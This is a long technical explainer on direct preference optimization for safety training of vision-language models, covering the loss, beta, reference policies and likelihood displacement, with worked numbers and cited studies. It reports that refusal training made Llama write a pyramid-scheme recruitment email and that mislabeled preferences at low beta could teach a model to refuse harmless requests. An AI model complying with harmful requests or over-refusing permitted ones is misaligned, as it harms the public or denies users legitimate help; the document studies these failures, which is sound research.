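The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the loss needs four numbers per pair: the log-probability of the chosen response under the policy and under the reference policy, and the same two for the rejected response. To compute each number, the software feeds the image, the question and the complete response through the model. It looks up the probability that the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for the response tokens only. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its two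 numbers before training starts.

Each number is a sum over the response's tokens, so length matters. If the log-probability of every token rises by 0.1, a 100-token response gains 10 and a 20-token response gains 2. Length gives no advantage at the start of training, because a long response is improbable under both policies and the ratio cancels this. But the same change per token widens the margin more in a longer response, so the longer chosen responses in SPA-VL could push a policy toward length. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open implementation, lists a variant that divides by the number of tokens to counter this bias.

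The image appears only as a condition in all four numbers. No term measures whether the response matches the image or whether the image made any difference. If the policy learns to warn against feeding a dog anything, the loss on the grapes pair falls just as it would if the policy had recognized the grapes. Only pairs with a harmless food, such as the carrot slices, could reveal this shortcut.

How the image encoding changes during training depends on which parts of the model the developers update. On SPA-VL, Zhang and colleagues trained the projector and the language model but froze the vision encoder, so their policy could learn to use the encoder's output differently but could not change that output. Software that truncates long prompts may also cut off some of the image patches, which take up hundreds of positions in the prompt. Hugging Face recommends turning truncation off for vision-language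 models.

### A worked pair

Suppose a chosen response of 60 tokens has a log-probability of −120 under the reference policy, and a rejected response of 40 tokens has a log-probability of −80. Both average −2 per token, so the chosen response is less probable only because it is longer. After training, the log-probabilities under the policy are −115 for the chosen response and −95 for the rejected one. Beta is 0.1, the default in the original paper and the value Zhang and colleagues used when they updated all unfrozen weights.

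| | Reference policy | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −120 | −115 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected response | −80 | −95 | −15 | −1.5 |

The log-ratios differ by 20, and multiplying by beta gives a reward margin of 2. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the loss is $-\log 0.88 = 0.127$. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so for every pair in the dataset both log-ratios are zero, the modelled probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$.

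Three quarters of the margin comes from making the rejected response less probable. Hugging Face says that training usually lowers the probability of rejected responses more than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

### The gradient

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Writing $m$ for the reward margin, the gradient for one pair is

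$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I,x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid I,x)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen response, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The same weight, $\sigma(-m)$, scales both terms. It is the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong preference, so badly ranked pairs contribute more to the gradient. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, has dropped to 0.12 in the worked pair, and would be 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2. The reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight.

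Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, without the weight. On a summarization task, the model produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability can fall without limit, so without the weight, training keeps making rejected responses less likely long after the model has stopped producing them. With the weight, each pair's influence fades once the model ranks it correctly by a clear margin.

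Raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one both change the same parameters, and the two responses often share many words. A training step that makes the rejected response less likely can therefore make the chosen one less likely too, even though the formula contains a term for raising its probability.

### A low loss with the rejected response still ahead

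In the worked pair, the rejected response has a log-probability of −95 and the chosen one −115, so the rejected response is still almost 500 million times as probable. The loss doesn't penalize this gap, because it compares each response's probability with its starting value under the reference policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an accuracy measure that matches this loss. It is the share of pairs in which the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The worked pair counts as a success by this measure. Training logs report almost the same measure as "reward accuracy", and even from a value of 100%, developers can't tell which response in a pair is more probable.

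In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard this as a fundamental flaw. They argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the best RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and that this condition fails when the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response.

This seems too strong. Suppose the true reward gap in the worked pair is 2. The best RLHF policy would then shift the difference between the log-probabilities by $2/0.1 = 20$, from −40 to −20, which is its current value in the worked pair. If many judges labelled the pair and 88% favored the chosen response, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of 2, the DPO loss would also be lowest at −20. Both methods would leave the rejected response ahead, which the derivation allows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can produce this result as the best compromise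 between reward and penalty.

Their argument about training speed is more convincing. With one label per pair, as in most real datasets, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. In principle, the chosen response would eventually become more likely than the rejected one, but only once the margin exceeds 4. The weight in the gradient is then 0.018, about a 28th of its starting value, so training may well end first. Yang and colleagues propose an extra constraint that pushes the policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one.

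The factor of 500 million doesn't show how much this matters for safety, because the log-probabilities describe two exact wordings, and the model is very unlikely to produce either word for word. There may be thousands of ways to phrase a warning and only a few natural ways to say "go ahead", so each warning could be improbable even for a model that nearly always warns. Safety for users depends on the total probability of all safe responses, which can't be measured from a single pair.

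### Assumptions that can fail

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per response can explain every comparison. Wills and colleagues explain how this restricts the preferences the model can fit. Suppose a judge prefers response A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, which means the judge must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 73%, no set of rewards fits all three rates, even though the judge's ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues also prove that a larger model can't fix this, because the limitation comes from the form of the loss.

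Safety labels could break the assumption. Under SPA-VL's harmlessness-first rule, a judge might compare three answers to the grapes question: a curt refusal, a useful answer with a trace of risk, and a very useful answer with a little more risk. A judge who misses small differences in risk would prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, both times for helpfulness. But when comparing the first with the third, the judge might notice the risk and pick the refusal. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of rewards can produce. Because SPA-VL has only one pair per prompt, its data can't show such a cycle directly. The conflict would instead appear as inconsistency between similar prompts, which the policy would have to average over.

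The formula for the best policy also assumes that the policy can take on any probability distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can happen when it can't. In their example, a model with one adjustable parameter starts with equal probabilities for three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. The average reward falls, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

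The example shouldn't be taken literally, because a model with billions of parameters can easily distinguish three responses. But all responses still share those parameters. Training on a safety dataset made up mostly of refusals preferred over harmful answers could, by the same mechanism, suppress a careful and helpful answer that appears in few pairs.

DPO still worked well in its first tests. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, a task for which they could compute the true reward. At any distance from the reference policy, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. These tests show that DPO can optimize the RLHF objective well in practice, but they used only text, and neither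 task was about safety.

### What the loss leaves out

A preference label records which response is better, but not by how much. A pair whose rejected response gives careless advice about a dog's diet starts with the same loss and weight as one whose rejected response explains how to build a weapon. The standard formula does not use the severity grades in BeaverTails-V. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to account for how distinguishable two responses are among DPO's key limitations. In safety training, a hundred pairs about minor lapses therefore outweigh ten about serious ones, unless developers change the mix of pairs or the loss.

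The loss also doesn't measure whether a response is safe. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so subtracting 10 from both changes nothing, and a pair of harmful responses gives the same loss as a pair of harmless ones with the same reward gap. Training therefore pushes up the chosen responses in SPA-VL even when they are unsafe, and no term in the loss favors a correct answer that neither response gave.

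That correct answer is one of many responses outside the pair, and the loss doesn't control what happens to any of them. In the worked pair, the rejected response loses about $10^{-35}$ of probability and the chosen one gains about $10^{-50}$, so nearly all of the lost probability goes to other responses. These amounts are negligible, but the same update also shifts the probabilities of many similar responses, some safe and some not. PPO's reward model may give a low score to a new kind of harmful answer when it appears, whereas developers using standard DPO have to generate and check responses separately to find out where the probability went.

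## The reference policy and beta

A safety dataset covers only a small part of what people use a vision-language model for. Developers still want the trained model to read charts and write fluent sentences as well as it did before, but the preference pairs contain little information about either skill. The reference policy, usually the model after earlier SFT, helps preserve these skills because the loss measures every change relative to it. Beta sets how strongly the loss penalizes those changes.

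### How the starting model shapes the result

The formula for the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Two responses with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. For example, if a fluent warning is a billion times more probable than a garbled one under the reference policy and both have the same reward, it stays a billion times more probable. In theory, DPO can therefore preserve fluency and general ability without any examples of them. Bad habits that don't affect the reward are also preserved.

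Suppose the reference policy refuses a certain harmful request 1% of the time, and refusing has a reward advantage of 1 over complying. If $p$ is the best policy's refusal rate, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\, e^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives the result for this starting point and two others.

| Beta | Multiplier | Reference refuses 0.001% | Reference refuses 1% | Reference refuses 10% |
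|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.007% | 7% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.15% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 18% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

At beta 0.5, a model that initially refuses 1% of the time should still comply 93% of the time after training, even though the reward favors refusal. At beta 0.1, it should almost always refuse. But a low beta can't fully make up for a very poor starting model. If the model initially refuses only once in 100,000 attempts, its refusal rate should reach only 18% at beta 0.1.

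A reward advantage of 1 means that judges would prefer the refusal only 73% of the time, but at beta 0.1 the best policy refuses almost every time. A low beta also amplifies mistaken preferences, so if the labels slightly favor refusing harmless requests, the model could learn to refuse most of them.

### When the loss flattens

The table describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. During training, each pair has less influence as the modelled preference for its chosen response approaches 1. A modelled preference of 0.95 requires a reward margin of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. The margin is beta times the difference between the two log-ratios, so at beta 0.1 that difference must reach about 29. This means that the chosen response's probability, divided by the rejected one's, must be about 6 trillion times what it was under the reference policy. At beta 0.5, the difference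 must reach only about 6, which corresponds to a factor of 361.

A factor of 6 trillion is less extreme than it sounds because it is spread over many tokens. The two responses in the earlier worked pair total 100 tokens, so each token's log-probability only has to change by an average of 0.29. On average, this makes each token of the chosen response about a third more probable and each token of the rejected one about a quarter less probable.

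Beta also scales the gradient. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that each pair's gradient has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the log-ratios. At the start of training, this weight is 0.25 at beta 0.5 and 0.05 at beta 0.1. The higher beta gives the larger weight until $\Delta$ reaches about 5, after which the lower beta does, because its loss is still far from flat. In a very short run, a high beta could therefore move the policy further than a low one. But AdamW, which Yuan and colleagues use, cancels most of a constant factor like beta because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

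### Why beta is not a limit on drift

In the RLHF objective, beta can fairly be described as controlling how far the policy can move from the reference, because the penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. The same description is often used for DPO, but the DPO loss is computed only on the stored pairs, and their margins would keep growing for as long as training continued, whatever the value of beta. The final size of the margins depends on the number and size of the updates, and therefore on the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the number of pairs.

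In SPA-VL, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on subsets of different sizes, each for one epoch, and the model became safer as the number of pairs grew. It complied with 98.1% of the plain AdvBench requests before training, 97.9% after training on 100 pairs, 91.5% after 1,000, 10.0% after 5,000, and none after 30,000. With eight pairs per update, 100 pairs amount to about a dozen updates, which hardly changed the model. Beta certainly doesn't explain the differences between subsets. The number of updates may explain only part of them, because larger subsets are also more varied.

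Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with PPO on the same data, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, nominally the same as beta. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in the image, the original model scored 85.9. The score fell to 82.8 after PPO on 30,000 pairs and to 78.6 after DPO, so PPO apparently preserved general ability better at the same coefficient. This may be partly because PPO applies its penalty to responses the policy is currently producing, but the PPO run also used half the learning rate of the DPO run.

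The results also depend on which weights the developers train. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which saves a lot of memory. With 30,000 pairs, DPO with LoRA reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 9.8%, while training the full language model and projector reduced it to 0.6%. Both versions scored zero on AdvBench, but the gap also appeared on the text-only requests in MM-SafetyBench, where the LoRA version gave harmful responses to 13.1% and the fully trained version gave none. The gap can't be attributed to LoRA alone, because the LoRA run also used a learning rate 20 times higher and processed 64 pairs per update instead of eight.

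Zhang and colleagues separately tested freezing the projector instead of training it, which raised attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 0.6% to 1.6% (from 4 to 11 harmful responses out of 672). They suggest that training the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images. That may be right, but a difference of seven responses is thin evidence.

### Settings in use

Several projects use nearly the same training settings. *SPA-VL* (Zhang et al.) used a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and one epoch, with the vision encoder frozen. *SAFEVID* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) used the same four settings for models that take video.

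| Preference training | Weights trained | Pairs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full | Projector and language model | Up to 93,258 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, LoRA | LoRA, rank 256 | 30,000 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Wang and colleagues (SafeVid) | All except the vision encoder | About 350,000 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Full model | 53,101 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
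| Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards* | LoRA, rank 8 | 30,000 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

All of these runs lasted one epoch. The agreement on beta isn't strong evidence that 0.1 is the best value, because that value was already the default in the original DPO paper. Zhang and colleagues also write that they chose their settings to test the dataset, not to get the best model.

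The last row shows how training settings can make a dataset harder to judge. Lou and colleagues trained three models on SPA-VL pairs and tested them on SaLAD, their benchmark of everyday hazards such as cycling without a helmet. Overall accuracy rose by 7.75 points for one model, 7.5 for another and only 1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is four more correct answers out of 400. Lou and colleagues conclude that existing safety data concentrates too much on overt harm. That may be right, but light training may also have limited the gains, because they trained small matrices, whose size is set by the rank, for a single epoch.

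### SFT before DPO

In the first table, with beta at 0.5, increasing the reference policy's refusal rate from 1% to 10% raises the optimal policy's refusal rate from 7% to 45%. This is the main argument for running SFT before DPO.

Wu and colleagues did this with ContraSafe-VL. They first ran SFT on the chosen responses from 20,000 randomly sampled examples, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They then ran preference training on the full dataset at a tenth of that rate, adding an SFT loss with a weight of 0.1 to directly increase the probability of the chosen response. They also combined DPO with a loss that compares two images, so the last column below isn't a result for DPO alone. The scores are the average share of harmless responses over eight safety benchmarks.

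| Model | Original | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.49 | 87.14 | 96.89 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.84 | 88.98 | 96.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.03 | 90.52 | 96.35 |

SFT helped the two weaker models a lot but made the strongest one, Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly less safe. This is probably because the SFT responses came from a pool of nine models, and many may have been no safer than what Qwen3-VL-8B would have written itself. SFT also did some damage to the weaker models that doesn't show in the averages. On JailBreakV, a set of jailbreak prompts, it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 72.50 to 54.29.

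After SFT, preference training brought all three models to within 0.6 points of each other. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the loss that compares images, since training the same SFT models on SPA-VL pairs without it gave averages of 93.77 to 95.27. It is unclear whether Qwen3-VL-8B needed SFT, because every preference run started from an SFT model.

Running SFT before DPO poses a further risk for strong models, because the SFT model normally becomes the reference policy and DPO then no longer penalizes distance from the original model. If SFT has damaged some ability, the reference policy preserves the damage.

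DPO alone can also make a strong model worse. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tests whether models foresee hidden dangers, reports that when a model already reasoned better than the responses in the BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL pairs, DPO on those pairs pushed it back toward simpler, template-like answers. A good reference policy evidently doesn't prevent this if the chosen responses are worse than what the model would have written.

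### What happens when developers vary beta

All the beta sweeps described here use text-only tasks, and only one measures safety. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) report the most detailed sweep in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 general preference pairs for up to three epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. The scores below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained Mistral model made the chosen response more probable than the rejected one.

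| Beta | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral-7B, chosen more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Output broke down | 70.4% |

The best values of beta were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the usual 0.1. But the best setting for Mistral left Tulu worse than before DPO, and halving it again made Tulu's output unusable. The share of pairs ranked correctly (last column) keeps rising even as Mistral's score drops, so a higher share doesn't guarantee better responses.

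Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. At low beta, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously. The token that ends a response was suppressed most strongly, and responses became longer. The small average of 0.29 per token in the worked pair can therefore be misleading, because the policy can reach the same margin through huge changes to a few tokens. The KL penalty applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent this.

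*Antislop* (2025) found the same tradeoff in training Gemma-3-12B to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases. At a beta of 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the model suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. At lower betas, down to 0.01, quality fell markedly.

In the safety sweep, by contrast, a higher beta changed the model more. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) used DPO to train a lightweight "policy patch" for a language model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3 cut toxicity from about 0.24 to 0.12, but perplexity, a rough measure of fluency (lower is better), rose from 10.8 to 13.2. At 0.7, safety barely improved further and fluency got worse. A higher beta could have this effect if training ended while it was still producing the larger updates, but that is only a guess.

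These results don't support copying a value of beta from one project to another. For safety training on images, it seems sensible to try several values and check both safety and general ability, since even the direction of beta's effect may depend on the rest of the setup.

### Using a different model as the reference

The reference policy doesn't have to be the starting model. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B against a stronger related model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and its best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, nearly matching the reference model's own 20.55. Llama-3-70B was a much stronger reference, at 34.40, but training against it gave a score of only 15.37.

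Tulu-2-7B showed the reverse pattern. Its best score rose from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama-3-70B as the reference, but was only 7.85 with the Mistral model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference needs to be similar to the model being trained, as Tulu-2 is built on Llama 2. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models and two references.

The best beta for each well-matched stronger reference was 1.0, 50 to 100 times higher than when the model served as its own reference. This makes sense, because staying close to a better model helps. A developer could apply the same idea to safety by choosing a safer reference, such as an adversarially trained one, though these experiments didn't test that.

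### Variants of beta, the reference and the loss

Some methods keep the DPO loss but change beta or the reference during training. β-DPO adjusts beta according to the quality of the data. TR-DPO updates the reference policy, so the trained policy can keep moving without being penalized for its whole distance from the starting point. Yuan and colleagues compared several such methods on text models, again with AlpacaEval 2. For Llama-3-8B, starting from an SFT-only version, TR-DPO scored 31.8 and standard DPO 24.3. For safety training, the drawback of a moving reference is that it gradually stops keeping the policy close to the original model, which helps preserve that model's abilities.

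Their own method, HyPO, changes the reference only for pairs where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. It treats the reference as neutral for those pairs, so the loss stays high until the model being trained gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the earlier worked pair, the rejected response is still ahead by 20 in log-probability, and the gradient weight is 0.12 under DPO and 0.88 under HyPO. HyPO scored 34.7 on the same test, though it also used a stronger reference and an extra margin. Without those additions, about half of its average gain over DPO remained.

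HyPO could cause problems with safety data because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, it can amplify wrong labels when the reference ranked the two responses correctly. Length is also a problem. In the worked pair, the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability only because that response is shorter. Chosen responses in SPA-VL are longer on average, so HyPO would update strongly on many pairs where the reference ranks the rejected response higher only because of length.

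Reference-free losses drop the frozen model and compare the policy's own probabilities. The scores below compare these losses with DPO but don't measure safety. Removing the reference without replacing it works less well. When Liu and colleagues did this, Mistral-7B's best score was 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were twice as long. To compensate, ORPO adds an SFT loss and SimPO corrects for response length. In a comparable setup, ORPO scored 14.7, beating an earlier DPO model trained at beta 0.1 (13.42) but not DPO at 0.01. The evidence for SimPO is stronger, because in Yuan and colleagues' tests it beat DPO on all four main models, even though they tried both 0.1 and 0.01 for DPO's beta.

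IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) keeps the reference but changes the shape of the loss. Its inventors were concerned that DPO can overfit its pairs and in effect ignore the KL penalty. IPO uses a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is again the difference between the log-ratios. At a beta of 0.1, its target is 5, and the loss rises if $\Delta$ exceeds it. Beta therefore sets a definite stopping point for each pair, which it doesn't do in DPO. But IPO controls only $\Delta$, so both responses can become less probable while $\Delta$ stays at its target.

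## When training makes the chosen response less likely

In the worked pair, training raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 15. Suppose instead that both log-probabilities fall, the chosen response's by 10 and the rejected one's by 30. The difference between the log-ratios is again 20, so at beta 0.1 the reward margin is still 2 and the loss is still 0.127. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely than before training.

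During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses toward zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found sharp falls on test data too, so the effect isn't confined to the training pairs.

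Probabilities add up to 1, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of the warning about grapes, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as "go ahead".

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues, who worked only with text models, first tested a model that reads a statement and answers in one word whether it agrees. After a short round of SFT, they trained it with DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers, for example with "No" chosen over "Never". The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten runs.

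| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

When the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, much of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. When the two were opposites, it went to harmless variants of the chosen word.

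The explanation lies in how a model picks its next token. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and it also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the hidden embedding, the higher that token's score. A DPO step on this pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction

$$W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$$

where $W$ is a token's stored vector. Every token whose vector points in that direction gains.

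Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is as an answer. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−1.5, −1) and "Yes" (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives the direction (0.5, 2). The step raises the score of "No" by 1.5 units and the score of "Yes" by 2.5, because the subtraction cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share, and what remains fits "Yes" better. Real models come close to this. In Gemma-2B, the part of the direction that lies along the vector for "No" has a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles to it has a length of 3.14.

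The damage can be temporary. In a version without the SFT step, "Yes" was among the three outputs whose probability rose most in Gemma-2B after 5 training steps in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, the probability of "No" had risen by 0.94 in all ten runs. But those steps all used the same pair, whereas safety training often uses each pair only once.

*ECHO* (2026) cites a related finding by Ren and Sutherland that lowering the probability of rejected tokens shifts probability toward tokens the base model already favored. In its own experiments with a loss that ranks several responses, 14 of 17 families of base models showed signs of an extreme version, in which the model ends up repeating a single token. This is a safety concern because the response a model favors next after a refusal may be a helpful answer to the harmful request.

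### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested a realistic case by trying to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the team preferred refusals to non-refusals. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one. The team trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

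Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on the test prompts. Nothing in the training data favored helpfulness over refusal, so the usual tradeoff between the two doesn't explain the drops.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two responses each declined in one sentence and offered other help, differing only in wording. After DPO, the model wrote the email.

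A pair of two refusals contains almost no information about safety, but DPO gives it the same initial weight as any other pair. To widen the margin, training has to lower the probability of the rejected refusal, and the chosen one is so similar that its probability tends to fall too. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so reward model errors weren't the cause. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals, which suggests that the problem is similarity between paired responses in general.

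This complicates the finding in *More is Less* that a model's own responses make the safest pairs. Razin and colleagues also used the model's own responses, but only two per prompt, and on prompts the model already tended to refuse. Sampling more responses and pairing a refusal with a non-refusal would probably avoid much of the problem, at least on prompts where the model sometimes complies.

Pairs of two safe responses don't always do this much harm. SPA-VL contains many of them, yet DPO on it made LLaVA far safer, probably because LLaVA rarely refused before the training, so refusals could not become much rarer. SPA-VL also takes the two responses in each pair from different models, which makes near-identical refusals less likely. I therefore expect the risk to be greatest when a recent vision-language model that already refuses well is given further safety training.

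### Scoring pairs by similarity

To find the risky pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^{+},\; \sum_{k} h_k^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k^{+} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^{+}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_k^{-}$ is the equivalent for the rejected response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first term measures how much the two responses overlap, and the second subtracts the chosen response's overlap with itself. The score is zero when the two sums are identical and strongly negative when they are at right angles. Higher scores predict more displacement, and computing them takes one pass through the data.

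The team tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets. From each, they took groups of 512 pairs at five CHES levels and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement perfectly for every model, and training on the low-scoring groups made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause of displacement, barely predicted it.

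CHES depends on length because nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in similar directions, so a long rejected response raises the score. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings instead of summing them. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

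Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback. A rule that drops only the pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply would discard less. *Beyond Reward Scoring* applied much the same rule to BeaverTails-V.

The chosen responses' log-probabilities make the result harder to interpret:

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average change in chosen log-probability | Refusal rate |
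|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −27.7 | Rose most |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs from many models | +24.9 | Did not fall |

After filtering, the chosen responses still became much less likely, but the model refused more often. The SFT term made the chosen responses more likely but helped less than filtering did. A fall in their log-probability is therefore a reason to check the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

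Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal. Their theory covers only the immediate effect of a training step and treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly.

### Pulling the chosen response back up

The simplest repair to the loss adds an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I, x)$$

The second term, the SFT loss, falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely, whatever happens to the rejected one. But $\alpha$ is hard to choose. At beta 0.1, DPO's gradient on the chosen response's log-likelihood has a weight of 0.05 at the start of training and 0.012 once the margin reaches 2, while the SFT term's weight stays at $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value used for ContraSafe-VL, the SFT term's weight would be twice DPO's at first and eight times DPO's later. *Rethinking DPO*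 (2025) argues more generally that an $\alpha$ large enough to fix DPO's problem lets the SFT term dominate training, which increases the risk of overfitting.

These figures assume that the software sums the SFT loss over the response's tokens. If it averages instead, the weight for a 60-token response drops to 0.0017, which is too small to have much effect. The same reported $\alpha$ may therefore mean very different amounts of SFT in different papers.

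*SLIME* (2026) combines an SFT-style term with a limit on how far training can lower the probability of individual tokens in the rejected response. The limit is there because rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them completely can also damage good language.

For vision-language models, Wang and colleagues added an anchor to DPO in *MDPO*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,x)} - \delta\right)$$

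With $\delta$ set to 0, the anchor pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above 0, so that the response ends up at least as likely as under the reference policy. If the chosen response's log-probability rises by 5, the anchor adds 0.47 to the loss. If it falls by 10, the anchor adds 1.31. DPO alone gives both versions of the worked pair a loss of 0.127, and the anchor raises these losses to 0.60 and 1.44.

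The anchor pushes the probability of the chosen response up but does not set a minimum, so the probability can still fall if other pairs push it down hard enough. Unlike the SFT term, the anchor pushes less as the response becomes more likely.

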